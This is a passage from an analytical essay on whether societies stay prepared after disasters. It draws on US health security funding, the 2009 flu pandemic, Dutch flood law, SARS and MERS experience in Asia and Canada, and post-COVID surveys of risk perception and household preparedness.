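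Two bills introduced in 2017 would have put money into a standing emergency fund for public health, but neither advanced. In the 2019 budget, Congress created a smaller $50 million reserve for infectious diseases, less than 1% of what it had spent on Ebola. It also moved a few activities from emergency money into the regular budget. Farberman and colleagues report that in 2020 annual funds replaced expiring money for global health security, and that Ebola training and treatment programmes received a small funding increase so they could continue.

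Funding for medical products fared better than funding for staff. In 2019 the federal government budgeted $1.9 billion to develop, buy and store emergency drugs, vaccines and supplies, twice the value of the two grants combined. Drug companies are organised and have something to sell, which fits Birkland's argument about who makes use of a disaster. But a vaccine may also be easier to defend in a budget hearing than a salary. Stockpiles can still run down. In 2009 the government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the masks that protect health workers, from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them.

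### The pandemic of 2009 and the charge of overreaction

The 2009 virus was a new H1N1 influenza strain that doctors first identified in Mexico and California in April. On 11 June WHO declared the first pandemic in 41 years. Most countries received vaccine only in the autumn, when the largest US wave was already peaking. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. A later modelling study estimated about 284,000 deaths, roughly 80% of them among people under 65. Even the higher figure is far below the toll of the 1957 or 1968 pandemic.

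Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that shortly before the declaration, WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. In June 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. That month the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's influenza guidance had taken money from drug companies. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made it easy to be suspicious.

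Harvey Fineberg, who had helped investigate the American swine flu programme of 1976, led the official review. His committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. It criticised the secrecy and the definition of a pandemic, which considered how far a virus had spread but not how severe it was. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. This warning received far less attention than the complaint that officials had done too much.

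In *Pandemic Risk*, a background paper for the World Bank, Jonas (2013) writes that global concern rose from 2005 to 2008 and then dropped rapidly when the 2009 pandemic proved mild. Planners already knew that pandemics vary in severity, and one mild case is very weak evidence that the next will also be mild. The 2009 pandemic could equally have served as a warning, because the vaccine arrived late and would have arrived just as late for a deadlier virus.

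France shows how accusations of overreaction could affect preparedness. The government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009, but fewer than six million people were vaccinated, and the health minister faced years of ridicule. By early 2020 the state had a little over 100 million surgical masks, compared with about a billion a decade earlier, and none of its former reserve of more protective masks. Embarrassment over 2009 made such reserves harder to defend. But officials had also made employers responsible for the more protective masks, and many of the old ones had expired.

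Some observers think that the criticism made WHO slower to act on Ebola. It declared an emergency in August 2014, about five months after Guinea confirmed its outbreak. The timing is consistent with this view, but there are other possible explanations. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) notes that critics blamed structural limits on the organisation and a lack of leadership in Geneva. WHO had also cut its outbreak budget, and internal messages later obtained by journalists showed that officials worried about offending African governments and harming their economies. Fear of another false alarm may have contributed to the delay, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

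### Whether "panic and neglect" fits

It is unclear who coined "panic and neglect", but Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, was an early and prominent user. *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president* (Edwards, 2017) quotes him describing "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" in April 2017. Kim said that 15 donors had shown interest in the bank's new pandemic fund after Ebola, but that only Japan and Germany remained. The same year, an expert group titled its report *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. Downs had already described much the same pattern in 1972, and Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020) credits Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porreca with a "fear-apathy cycle" in 2016.

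The phrase fits the emergency supplements and Kim's donors well, but it fits the regular American grants less well because they jumped once, after 2001, and then shrank over many years without vanishing. Neither avian influenza nor the 2009 pandemic stopped the state grant's decline, and Ebola had little effect on it. The programmes also had steady political support, and *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes sixteen years of backing from both parties. In 2019 a state health department received about half as much federal preparedness money as in 2002, but before 2001 it had received very little.

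Inflation caused a good part of the 49% fall in the state grant's real value. The grant fell by 28% in nominal terms, and rising prices accounted for the rest. Inflation can cut a budget without anyone voting for the cut or noticing it. One protection is a law that fixes what a programme must achieve, instead of leaving each year's funding to negotiation. The Netherlands has used this approach for flood protection.

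### The Dutch flood of 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes across the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too low. Johan van Veen of the national water authority had been developing plans to close off the region's sea inlets, and he and his colleagues had presented one only days before the storm. The war and the cost of rebuilding afterwards had kept such work a low priority.

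Within three weeks the government appointed the Delta Commission, which recommended raising dikes and damming most of the inlets to shorten the coastline that had to be defended. Parliament put the plan into law with the Delta Act of 1958. Successive governments continued the work for more than three decades. The last large sea barrier in the original scheme opened in 1986, and another, near Rotterdam, opened in 1997. When fishermen and environmentalists objected to closing the Eastern Scheldt inlet in the 1970s, the government kept the flood protection but switched to a more expensive barrier that stays open except in storms.

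The commission also asked how safe the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as an economic problem. Raising a dike costs money now, but makes a flood less likely in every later year. It is worth adding height until one more centimetre costs as much as the flood losses it prevents. Suppose each extra metre costs *k* and the chance of a flood falls exponentially with height, at a rate *α* per metre. If a flood would cause a loss of *V*, and *r* is the yearly discount rate, the best yearly chance of a flood is

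*rk* / (*αV*).

The date of the last flood does not appear in this formula. A town that flooded last year and one that last flooded a century ago should have the same standard if they have the same amount to lose and the same costs. As a region grows richer, *V* rises and the dikes should become safer, even if everyone has forgotten the disaster. For the densely populated centre of Holland, the commission chose a water level expected only once in 10,000 years, though Van Dantzig's own calculation gave a stricter standard.

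These standards guided construction from the start, but they took more than forty years to become general law. In early 1995 high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The dikes held, but the Dutch treated the event as a near disaster. The Flood Defences Act, in force from 1996, set a standard for each protected area and required regular inspections against it. A law passed in 2011 added a Delta Fund, with spending planned well over a decade ahead, and a commissioner who proposes a programme to the government every year.

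The Dutch already had local water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century, to maintain the dikes. The boards levy their own taxes for water management, so they do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for each year's money, as an American health department does. A round of inspections that ended in 2011 found that about a third of the main defences fell short of the standard. The Dutch had let some of their protection slip too, but the law set a numerical standard and required them to correct any shortfall that inspections found.

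These features came together in one country, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Geography also helped, because about a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Dikes also protect people for decades, whereas vaccine stocks expire. The same storm killed about 300 people in England, which had no comparable national standard. A committee recommended a barrier across the Thames in 1954, and London got one in 1982. A disaster can therefore lead to lasting protection without the Dutch system, though in this case it took nearly thirty years and covered only one river.

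Lasting fear was probably not part of the reason the Dutch kept paying the water boards' taxes every year. Most had never experienced a serious flood, and in 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that Dutch citizens knew strikingly little about their flood risk or who was managing it.

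## Places hit by SARS and MERS: whether the experience lasted

For disease, the strongest evidence of lasting readiness comes from the places that severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) reached in 2003. SARS first appeared in Guangdong, southern China, in November 2002, and the WHO counted about 8,100 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and territories. The viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 are closely related, so anyone who had learned from SARS could apply the lessons 17 years later. By comparison, the extra insurance that Americans buy after a flood is gone within nine years.

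### What people searched for in January 2020

*Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) compares Google searches in 28 places that had SARS cases in 2003 with searches in 150 that had none. The searches date from 20 to 31 January 2020, when the Wuhan outbreak was in the news but most countries had no cases. The comparison leaves out mainland China, which blocks Google. Google scores interest in a word from 0 to 100, according to its share of all searches in a place.

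Ru and colleagues report that people in places with SARS cases searched for "SARS" about twice as intensively as people elsewhere, and that people in the ten places with SARS deaths searched five times as intensively. These multiples are rough. The search score was 5.8 points higher in places with cases, and they divided that by 2.6, the average for all 178 places. Dividing by the average for places without SARS would give a larger multiple. But three quarters of all places scored 1 or less, so the averages depend on a few places with high scores. The estimate for places with deaths is also very imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0 to 29 points.

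Searches for "coronavirus" followed the same pattern. In countries without SARS experience, interest reached a similar level only in March, when the virus was spreading widely outside China. Search data measure attention, however, and don't show what people believed or did.

### How governments reacted to rising cases

Ru and colleagues then studied six kinds of restriction in 142 countries up to 10 May 2020. They counted a restriction only in its strictest form, such as closing every school. For each restriction, they followed a country from the day of its first confirmed case until the restriction took effect. They estimated how the chance of imposing a restriction on a given day changed as cases rose, and whether it changed faster in countries that had SARS deaths.

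The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows how many times more likely a government became to impose each measure on a given day when its cases grew tenfold.

| Measure | Countries without SARS deaths | Countries with SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 4.0 | 22 |
| Closing all but essential workplaces | 2.1 | 21 |
| Cancelling public events | 5.4 | 11 |
| Banning gatherings of ten or more | 1.4 | 3.1 |
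| Restricting movement within the country | 2.5 | 11 |
| Closing borders to travellers | 1.6 | 5.8 |

(The paper itself puts the differences at 65% to 195%, but it gets those percentages by dividing one ratio by another, and they don't mean what they appear to.)

A government that did nothing until it had 500 cases and then closed everything would show a strong reaction to rising numbers in this analysis, even though it started late. The model has a separate term for the starting level, but Ru and colleagues don't report it. The six measures also leave out testing and contact tracing, which some of the best-prepared governments used to avoid closures. Singapore, where 33 people died of SARS, kept its schools open until April. *Effective COVID-19 Control*, a comparison of responses in Asia, gives more direct evidence on timing. It found that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore, which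 all had SARS deaths, were much faster than others at the start.

### Whether SARS was the reason

Outside mainland China, 412 of the 425 SARS deaths were in Hong Kong, Canada, Taiwan and Singapore. France, Malaysia, the Philippines, South Africa, Thailand and Vietnam had five or fewer each. Because so few places were badly hit, anything else they have in common could explain the result. Three of the four are rich, capably governed and close to China.

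Ru and colleagues adjusted for the size of the economy, population, current COVID-19 cases, China's share of the country's trade, and continent. Continent is a crude stand-in for distance from China, since Taiwan and Yemen are both in Asia, and none of these variables measures how well a government works or how much air travel a place has. SARS spread by plane, so the places it reached in 2003 tended to have many travellers from southern China. People there had good reason to worry in January 2020 even if they had forgotten SARS.

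Ru and colleagues also checked their results without Asian countries. The results held, but only three of the remaining countries had SARS deaths, and France and South Africa had one each. South Africans also call their tax authority, the South African Revenue Service, "SARS", so many of their searches for the word were surely about tax. The results for "coronavirus" avoid that problem. Comparing countries by cases instead of deaths brings in 15 countries outside Asia, but most had fewer than ten cases. It's hard to believe that a single patient in Romania in 2003 left the country more alert in 2020, and links with Asia seem a likelier explanation.

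The journal version, *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021), adds that residents of places with SARS experience complied better with social distancing. Stock markets in those places also fell further when people there began searching, which shows that investors acted on their worries. The 2020 abstract also reported that places with no SARS deaths had far more COVID-19 cases and deaths by May. The 2021 abstract rightly omits that claim, because it came from a simple comparison of averages.

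Other researchers have since compared outcomes, with conflicting results. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that countries with more SARS cases in 2003 had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths in 2020, after adjusting for 20 other factors such as income, hospital beds and trust in government. It did not adjust for region or distance from China. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 80 countries, those with experience of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola tended to lose more years of life. But it treated all such experience equally, so the United States, with 27 probable SARS cases and no deaths, counted the same as a country that had a serious outbreak.

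Japan had no SARS cases, yet it had the lowest excess mortality of the 30 countries that Jamison and colleagues compared. Experience with SARS may have helped its neighbours, but a country in the region could do well without it, which makes it harder to credit SARS with East Asia's success.

### Company leaders who remembered SARS

Comparing companies within China rules out differences between national governments as an explanation. Liu and Marquis (2025), in *Shifting Gears Amid COVID‐19*, studied when listed Chinese companies began making protective equipment such as masks. Companies started sooner if their leaders had been young adults in areas with many SARS infections in 2003. Poor stock returns have a similarly lasting effect on young investors.

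*Why did some firms quickly shift to PPE production during COVID-19?*, a summary of the study, also reports that leaders exposed to more positive news coverage of SARS in 2003 reacted more slowly in 2020. Aassve and colleagues found that the 1918 influenza damaged trust more in neutral countries, and press freedom may explain why. A government that plays down an outbreak may therefore weaken what people learn from it. Still, making masks in early 2020 was profitable as well as prudent, and firms that did so were responding to an outbreak rather than preparing for one.

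Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder but Wiser*, provide weaker evidence. They counted every Chinese company founded before 2003 as having SARS experience, and found that these companies earned higher returns on their assets during 2020 than younger ones, particularly in cities that had more SARS cases. But the older companies may have done better because they had more cash, more customers and better relations with their banks.

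### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had only three SARS cases and no deaths, but it was hit much harder in 2015 by Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. A businessman who returned from Bahrain in May fell ill and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. The virus then spread from hospital to hospital, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Five patients infected 153 of them.

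According to *Infectious disease-related laws*, government auditors found that health officials started tracing contacts late and stopped too early. Hospitals also had no approved test kits. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) uses Birkland's theory of focusing events to describe what happened next. Epidemiologists organised around the issue, the National Assembly held nine hearings, and medical experts asked for an emergency approval system like the one in the United States. The government adopted such a system by adding two clauses to its rules on medical devices, and first used it in August 2016 for MERS and Zika tests.

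Parliament also changed the law on infectious diseases. Shin and Ki (2026), in *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, list the main reforms:

- The health ministry gained 30 posts for epidemiological investigators, and local governments gained their own.
- During an outbreak, officials had to publish where infected people had been.
- People in hospital or quarantine could get paid leave and help with living costs.
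- Hospitals that treated patients with infectious diseases could claim compensation for their losses.

Another change let investigators trace patients through card payments, phone locations and security cameras.

South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, with four known cases, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station. Lee Hyuk-min, a laboratory doctor who was there, said companies heard that emergency approval was coming, "so hurry up and develop the kits" (The Japan Times, 2020). The first approval followed on 4 February, and three days later 47 hospitals and private laboratories began testing. This raised national capacity from about 2,000 tests a day to 20,000. Getting private laboratories ready took about ten days, compared with about 60 for Zika in 2016, partly because officials could reuse the 2016 procedures. The extra capacity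 came shortly before a large outbreak in a church in Daegu came to light on 18 February.

The United States also approved a test on 4 February. By 25 February it had tested 425 people, while South Korea had tested more than 35,000. Kim attributes the gap to the disasters that led each country to pass its emergency approval law. Congress passed its law after the anthrax letters so that officials could hand out drugs and vaccines quickly, while South Korea passed its law to find infected people. South Korea's system did not cover vaccines, and this later slowed its vaccination, which started in February 2021, more than two months after the United States.

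This neat explanation leaves out some plain mistakes. The first American test kits were faulty, and regulators took until the end of February to let other laboratories use their own tests. The anthrax attack did not make those errors inevitable.

Kim's broader point, that each country had prepared for a repeat of its own disaster, still fits much of the record. MERS spread mainly in hospitals, and South Korea afterwards improved testing, tracing and isolation wards. Shin and Ki list no stockpiling reforms between MERS and COVID-19, and such reforms came only in response to the mask shortages of 2020.

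Koreans also had to accept a good deal of intrusion. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) cites a survey from early March 2020 in which 78% of respondents agreed that the government should relax human rights protections to contain the virus. Witek and Schwartz attribute some of this cooperation to the recent memory of MERS. Mask wearing had other causes too, since many Koreans already wore masks against seasonal dust.

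South Korea's MERS outbreak came less than five years before COVID-19, so the country's experience can't show whether readiness lasts much longer than that. Witek and Schwartz cite a theory that safety precautions begin to slacken within a year or two of a disaster and have decayed badly after ten years. Taiwan is a harder test because its SARS outbreak was in 2003.

### Taiwan after SARS

In April 2003 the authorities in Taipei sealed off a hospital with about 1,000 patients, staff and visitors inside. SARS killed 37 people in Taiwan that year. In 2004 the government opened a permanent National Health Command Center. During an epidemic, a commander there can direct work across ministries and local governments, which might otherwise spend the first weeks disagreeing about who is in charge. Officials used this command system in the 2009 influenza pandemic and again in 2013, when a dangerous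 bird flu appeared in China.

Taiwan also found a way to keep its masks from expiring. From 2011, its disease control agency regularly sold the oldest protective equipment in the central stockpile to hospitals and local health offices for everyday use, and replaced it with new stock. The agency therefore did not have to persuade anyone to pay for a whole new stockpile every few years.

On 31 December 2019, the day news of the Wuhan outbreak became public, Taiwanese officials began boarding planes from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. Taiwan opened its epidemic command center on 20 January, a day before its first case. Within about a week, the government had banned mask exports and linked travel records to the national health insurance database so doctors could see where a patient had been. In a March 2020 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Wang, Ng and Brook counted at least 124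 measures in five weeks. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had reported seven deaths from COVID-19 among more than 23 million people.

Taiwan is the clearest case of readiness that survived for 17 years after SARS, but the memory of SARS was only one of the things sustaining it. Taiwan is also close to China, distrusts the Chinese government and is not a member of the WHO, so it had a standing reason to watch for outbreaks itself. Its readiness also had gaps. When the virus got past border controls in May 2021, hardly anyone had been vaccinated, and more than 800 people died by the end of the year.

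Mainland China, with 349 SARS deaths, had even more to learn from. SMU City Perspectives' *Before COVID-19, there was SARS* describes a new emergency law in 2007, training for officials and a national office to coordinate responses. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* finds that large-scale measures began within two months of the first case, compared with about five months for a nationwide response to SARS. Yet police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease, and the government did not confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. The new laws and offices did little to help while local officials had reasons to hide bad news.

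### Canada after SARS

SARS killed 44 people in Canada, slightly more than in Taiwan, and nearly all the Canadian deaths were in and around Toronto. Canada then did most of what a country is supposed to do after an outbreak. Ontario held a public inquiry, whose report, *Spring of Fear*, called for steady funding and good stocks of protective equipment. The federal government set up the Public Health Agency of Canada to anticipate and respond to new threats. Canada already had an admired early-warning unit, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scanned the world's news for signs of outbreaks.

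Witek and Schwartz describe how Canada's preparedness declined. A 2010 audit found that officials did not know exactly what the national stockpile contained. Spending on warehouse leases for the stockpile fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, and when one warehouse closed that year, staff disposed of two million expired N95 masks. After a change to the law, the chief public health officer no longer ran the public health agency and became an adviser. In late 2018, managers told the early-warning unit to focus on domestic matters. In 2020, some Canadian doctors had to reuse masks.

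Witek and Schwartz blame fading public attention and a federal government that wanted to shrink the state, though the next government did little to reverse the damage. They conclude that the agency lacked the independence to defend its own work, and suggest making such bodies answer to the legislature or requiring special majorities to overrule their advice. Much of their evidence comes from reports by investigative journalists, who look for failures, and Witek and Schwartz had fewer such reports for South Korea. However, this bias does not easily account for the expired masks.

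Canada had retained some alertness from SARS. Ru and colleagues found early attention and a sharp response to rising cases in places with SARS deaths, including Canada, and Canada's reported COVID-19 death rate by the end of 2021 was about a third of the American one. Unlike masks and warning systems, alertness can go years without upkeep and return when a similar virus appears in the news. Taiwan and Canada had about the same number of SARS deaths, so the size of the shock does not explain why only Taiwan kept its masks usable.

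### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. With the Economist Intelligence Unit, they scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions about each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its wider political and economic risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average score was 40.2. South Korea came ninth, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. The index did not score Taiwan.

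A few months later the ranking looked badly wrong. The United States and Britain had some of the highest death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand had almost no deaths. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between index scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

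The publishers replied that the index measured what a country had available, not whether its leaders would use it. They had also warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and had ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare. This is a fair answer to anyone who read the top score as a forecast, but it also means that a government cannot use its score to judge how well it would cope. Canada ranked fifth in the same year that it threw away those two million masks. The researchers worked from published documents, which can show that a plan exists but rarely whether anyone has practised it.

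A better defence of the index is that simple comparisons of death figures make poor countries look more successful than they were. These countries tend to have low scores, but they also have younger populations and leave more deaths uncounted. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both problems in *BMJ Global Health* and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. But the link disappeared when they used the excess death estimates of the WHO or *The Economist*. The index may therefore help distinguish well-equipped countries from badly equipped ones, but rank the rich ones poorly. Its second edition, published in December 2021, ranked the United States first again.

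## What individuals believed and did from 2020 to 2026

Outside a few places, people knew SARS only from the news, whereas COVID-19 gave most of the world first-hand experience. In February 2025, 72% of American adults told Gallup they had caught it or suspected they had. In an Axios/Ipsos poll that ended a few days later, 39% said they knew someone who had died of it. If experience makes people prepare, surveys taken since 2020 should show it, but most of those surveys are American, and few have answers to the same questions from before the pandemic.

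### What people feared while the virus spread

Botzen, Duijndam and colleagues surveyed 3,600 Dutch homeowners in June and July 2020, after the first wave (*Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, 2022). The more certain people were that they had already had COVID-19, the higher they rated their chance of catching it. People whose close friends or relatives had been infected also gave higher estimates, but this link was less than a third as strong. After accounting for these experiences, the analysis detected no link between people's estimates and the official infection rate in their municipality. The availability heuristic would produce this pattern, because people recall their own illness more easily than a local statistic.

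An infection usually gives some immunity, so people who had just had COVID-19 should, if anything, have rated their risk lower than others did. Availability may explain why they didn't, but so may differences in exposure or anxiety. A bus driver was more exposed than someone working from home, before and after the survey. Tests were also scarce that spring, so an anxious person may have been quicker to blame a cough on the virus. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

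People who had been sicker expected a worse illness if they caught the virus, but those who had lost a relative or close friend did not. About a quarter of respondents at least partly agreed that the chance of infection was too low to worry about. Forty-five percent put their own chance of infection within a year at one in 1,000 or less, although about 5% of the Dutch population had already had the virus.

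People became less worried about COVID-19 as the pandemic went on, even though more of them had direct experience of it. Popular Science's *Why people cared less about catching COVID when it mattered most* reports that Americans rated their personal risk highest in April 2020, during the smallest of the country's first three waves. The share who said they were quarantining themselves peaked at 55% that month and had dropped to 13% by early 2021, when cases were still high. A July 2022 survey that Giving Compass republished found that more Americans than before knew someone who had died of COVID-19 or had lasting symptoms, yet fewer were worried and far fewer wore masks.

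People seem to have grown used to the threat of COVID-19. Wolff and Larsen (2024), in *Pre- and post-pandemic risk perceptions and worries*, cite a study by Grillo and colleagues which found that perceived risk fell over time even as objective measures of the threat rose. Dyer and Kolic (2020), in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, found a similar pattern in 19 million tweets from 12 countries, posted between March and June 2020. Words expressing anxiety and anger peaked in mid-to-late March. Words about death kept becoming more common, but in calmer and more analytical tweets. Dyer and Kolic call this psychophysical numbing. Over so short a period, though, deaths rose as the news grew older, so it is hard to tell whether people became numb to the rising death toll or the initial surprise wore off.

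Concern fell partly because people learned more about the disease. *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic* reports that, over five rounds of a survey in Hong Kong, the share of respondents who considered COVID-19 serious fell from 97.4% to 77.2%, while the share who thought their chances of surviving an infection were good rose from 18.6% to 67.2%. Most of these respondents were under 45 and in good health, so they had greatly overestimated the danger at first, and their later answers were more accurate.

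Other evidence counts against habituation as a full explanation. *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* followed the same people from March to August 2020. They thought infection more likely when the virus was more common where they lived, so they were still noticing the danger. *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?* compared two surveys in Taiwan and found people more worried in the second but less willing to take precautions. If they had got used to the virus, they should have worried less. The study suggests vaccination as the reason instead. Vaccinated people can sensibly relax other precautions while still fearing the disease.

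### What people did in England

The largest record of behaviour comes from REACT-1, a study that tested random samples of people in England for the virus and asked them about their habits. Steyn, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues analysed almost 2.2 million responses in *Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England from June 2020 to March 2022* (2025). Caution peaked in January 2021, during the third national lockdown, when about 89% of people reported no close contact the day before with anyone outside their household. That share fell to 51% in January 2022 and 41% in March 2022. Mask wearing lasted longer, at 92% in both Januaries before falling to 63% in March 2022.

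In that last month 6.4% of people tested positive, the highest level the study recorded. This alone does not show that the public had stopped caring, because taking fewer precautions in 2022 was a reasonable response for most people. The government had lifted its last legal restrictions in February, and Steyn and colleagues found that behaviour closely followed the strictness of the rules throughout. Vaccines and a milder variant had also made an infection much less dangerous than in January 2021.

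The correlation between rules and caution doesn't prove that the rules caused the caution, because governments tighten restrictions when infections rise, and people would be more careful then anyway. March 2022 is more informative because people became less cautious as the rules were eased, even though infections were rising. Still, nearly two thirds of people wore masks weeks after the law had stopped requiring it. The habit apparently didn't last for years, at least in America, where only 5% of adults told Gallup in February 2025 that they wore a mask always or very often, and 54% said they never did.

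### Preparation at home

An annual Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) survey of about 7,000 American adults is the best source on whether people prepared for the next outbreak, rather than just responding to the current one, for example by wearing masks. In 2021 FEMA began asking, "What have you done to prepare for a pandemic in the last year?" Respondents choose from 12 steps, and FEMA counts anyone who has taken at least three as prepared. Mitcham and Watson (2025), in *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness*, compared the first three years of answers with answers to the same question about disasters in general.

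| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took three or more steps for a pandemic | 54.0% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Took three or more steps for a disaster | 62.0% | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| Average number of steps for a pandemic | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Average number of steps for a disaster | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

In each of those years, at least 80% of respondents said a pandemic was likely or very likely to affect them. Neither measure is good enough to show that people went on believing in the danger but stopped acting on it. The likelihood question asked about a pandemic's effect on the respondent's own area while COVID-19 was still spreading, so someone could answer "very likely" without having any view about the next pandemic.

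The measure of action has several flaws:

- It counts only the past year. A family that filled a cupboard in 2020 and left it full counts as unprepared in 2022.
- The 2021 survey asked about a year in which people were living through the pandemic, so many of the steps it recorded were part of the response.
- The 12 steps come from FEMA's work on storms and earthquakes. Learning evacuation routes and insuring property count, while getting vaccinated and keeping masks or tests at home are not on the list.
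- People in the western states made up 37% of the 2021 sample and 24% of the 2023 sample, even after weighting. The second figure is close to their real share of the population.

The survey method also changed. FEMA's *2022 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2023) describes a mix of telephone interviews and web questionnaires, whereas the 2023 survey used only the web. Between those two years, the share of people who said that they or their family had ever experienced the effects of a pandemic rose from 54% to 78%. New infections cannot plausibly explain a 24-point rise so late in the pandemic, so the samples must have differed or respondents must have understood the question differently. The two-point fall in preparation from 2022 to 2023 is therefore not evidence of a real decline.

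The larger fall after 2021 is probably real. Over the two years, the share of respondents prepared for a pandemic fell by almost 13 points, while the share prepared for disasters fell by one point. The same people answered both questions from the same list, so a change in the sample should have affected both sets of answers.

Household emergency supplies may not have fallen. According to FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024), the share of people who felt prepared for a pandemic rose from 61% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, and the share who said they had been prepared for more than a year rose from 38% to 45%. The share who had assembled or updated supplies for a pandemic in the past year rose from 27% to 36%. That last increase is hard to attribute to COVID-19, because the share who had done so for disasters in general rose more, from 33% to 48%.

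None of these figures shows whether households were better prepared in 2023 than in 2019. FEMA asked part of its sample about disease outbreaks in 2015, but it has no earlier answers to the question it introduced in 2021. The nearest substitute is its longer series on disasters in general. In that series, the share of people who had taken three or more steps to prepare rose from 46% in 2017 to 57% in 2018 and 68% in 2020, then was back at 57% in 2023. These figures differ slightly from Mitcham and Watson's, which exclude people who answered "don't know". The changes in method make exact comparisons unsafe, but if COVID-19 had left a strong general habit of preparing, it should be visible in this series.

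Confidence in being able to prepare set prepared people apart more than fear of a pandemic did. In Mitcham and Watson's analysis, people who were extremely confident that they could prepare had about three to four and a half times the odds of having done so, compared with people who had no such confidence. Rating a pandemic very likely was clearly linked with preparation in 2021 and 2023 but not in 2022. Confidence may partly follow from having prepared. Still, only 48% of people in FEMA's 2023 survey both thought that preparing for a pandemic would help and felt able to do it, while 82% thought one likely. Many people may have done little because they did not know what would help.

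Later figures are scarce. FEMA ran the survey, the country's main measure of household preparedness, again in 2024. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report* summarises the general findings: most people had taken some steps, but few could last more than two weeks without water or power. According to FEMA's *National Household Survey* (2025), the agency publishes each survey's data only around the time the next results appear. In its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2025), FEMA said it planned to run the survey only every other year and had modified the questions. These changes make it harder to compare household preparedness over time.

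### Whether people expect another pandemic

Surveys of tourists in Norway allow a rare comparison of perceived risk before and after COVID-19. Wolff and Larsen asked 2,669 tourists in the summer of 2012, and 956 in the summer of 2022, to rate the risks of their current trip on a scale from 1 to 7. The perceived risk of infectious disease rose by less than half a point, while the perceived risks of terrorism, food poisoning, accidents and crime all fell slightly. General travel worries, measured separately, were also lower in 2022 than in 2019.

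People gave these ratings at the time, so faulty memories of how safe they used to feel cannot distort the comparison. The results suggest that people changed their minds about the danger that had materialised without becoming more fearful in general. But the virus was still circulating in 2022, so tourists may have been judging that summer's risk correctly. The most worried people may also have stayed at home, though Wolff and Larsen note that Norway received only 16% fewer international tourists than in 2019.

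In February 2025, 58% of American adults told Gallup that they were worried about another global pandemic in their lifetime, though only 16% were very worried. Only 21% feared catching COVID-19 in 2025, down from an average of 53% between April and November 2020. Worry about a future pandemic was therefore nearly three times as common as worry about COVID-19, which suggests that people were not thinking only about the latest disease.

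In a YouGov poll from April 2025, described in Mahoning Matters' *How likely is a new pandemic in the future?*, 69% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that the United States would have a widespread outbreak of a new infectious disease within ten years. This suggests that Americans had not forgotten the danger five years after COVID-19 began. An informed planner who put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 4.3% would estimate a ten-year chance of about 36%, but the comparison doesn't show that the public was too pessimistic, because a widespread outbreak in one country is a much broader category than a pandemic and "somewhat likely" has no fixed probability.

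The parties disagreed much more about worry than about likelihood.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about another pandemic in their lifetime (Gallup, February 2025) | 78% | 57% | 34% |
| Expect a widespread new outbreak within ten years (YouGov, April 2025) | 85% | 63% | 61% |
| Say the government is less prepared than in 2020 (KFF, June 2026) | 67% | 41% | 14% |

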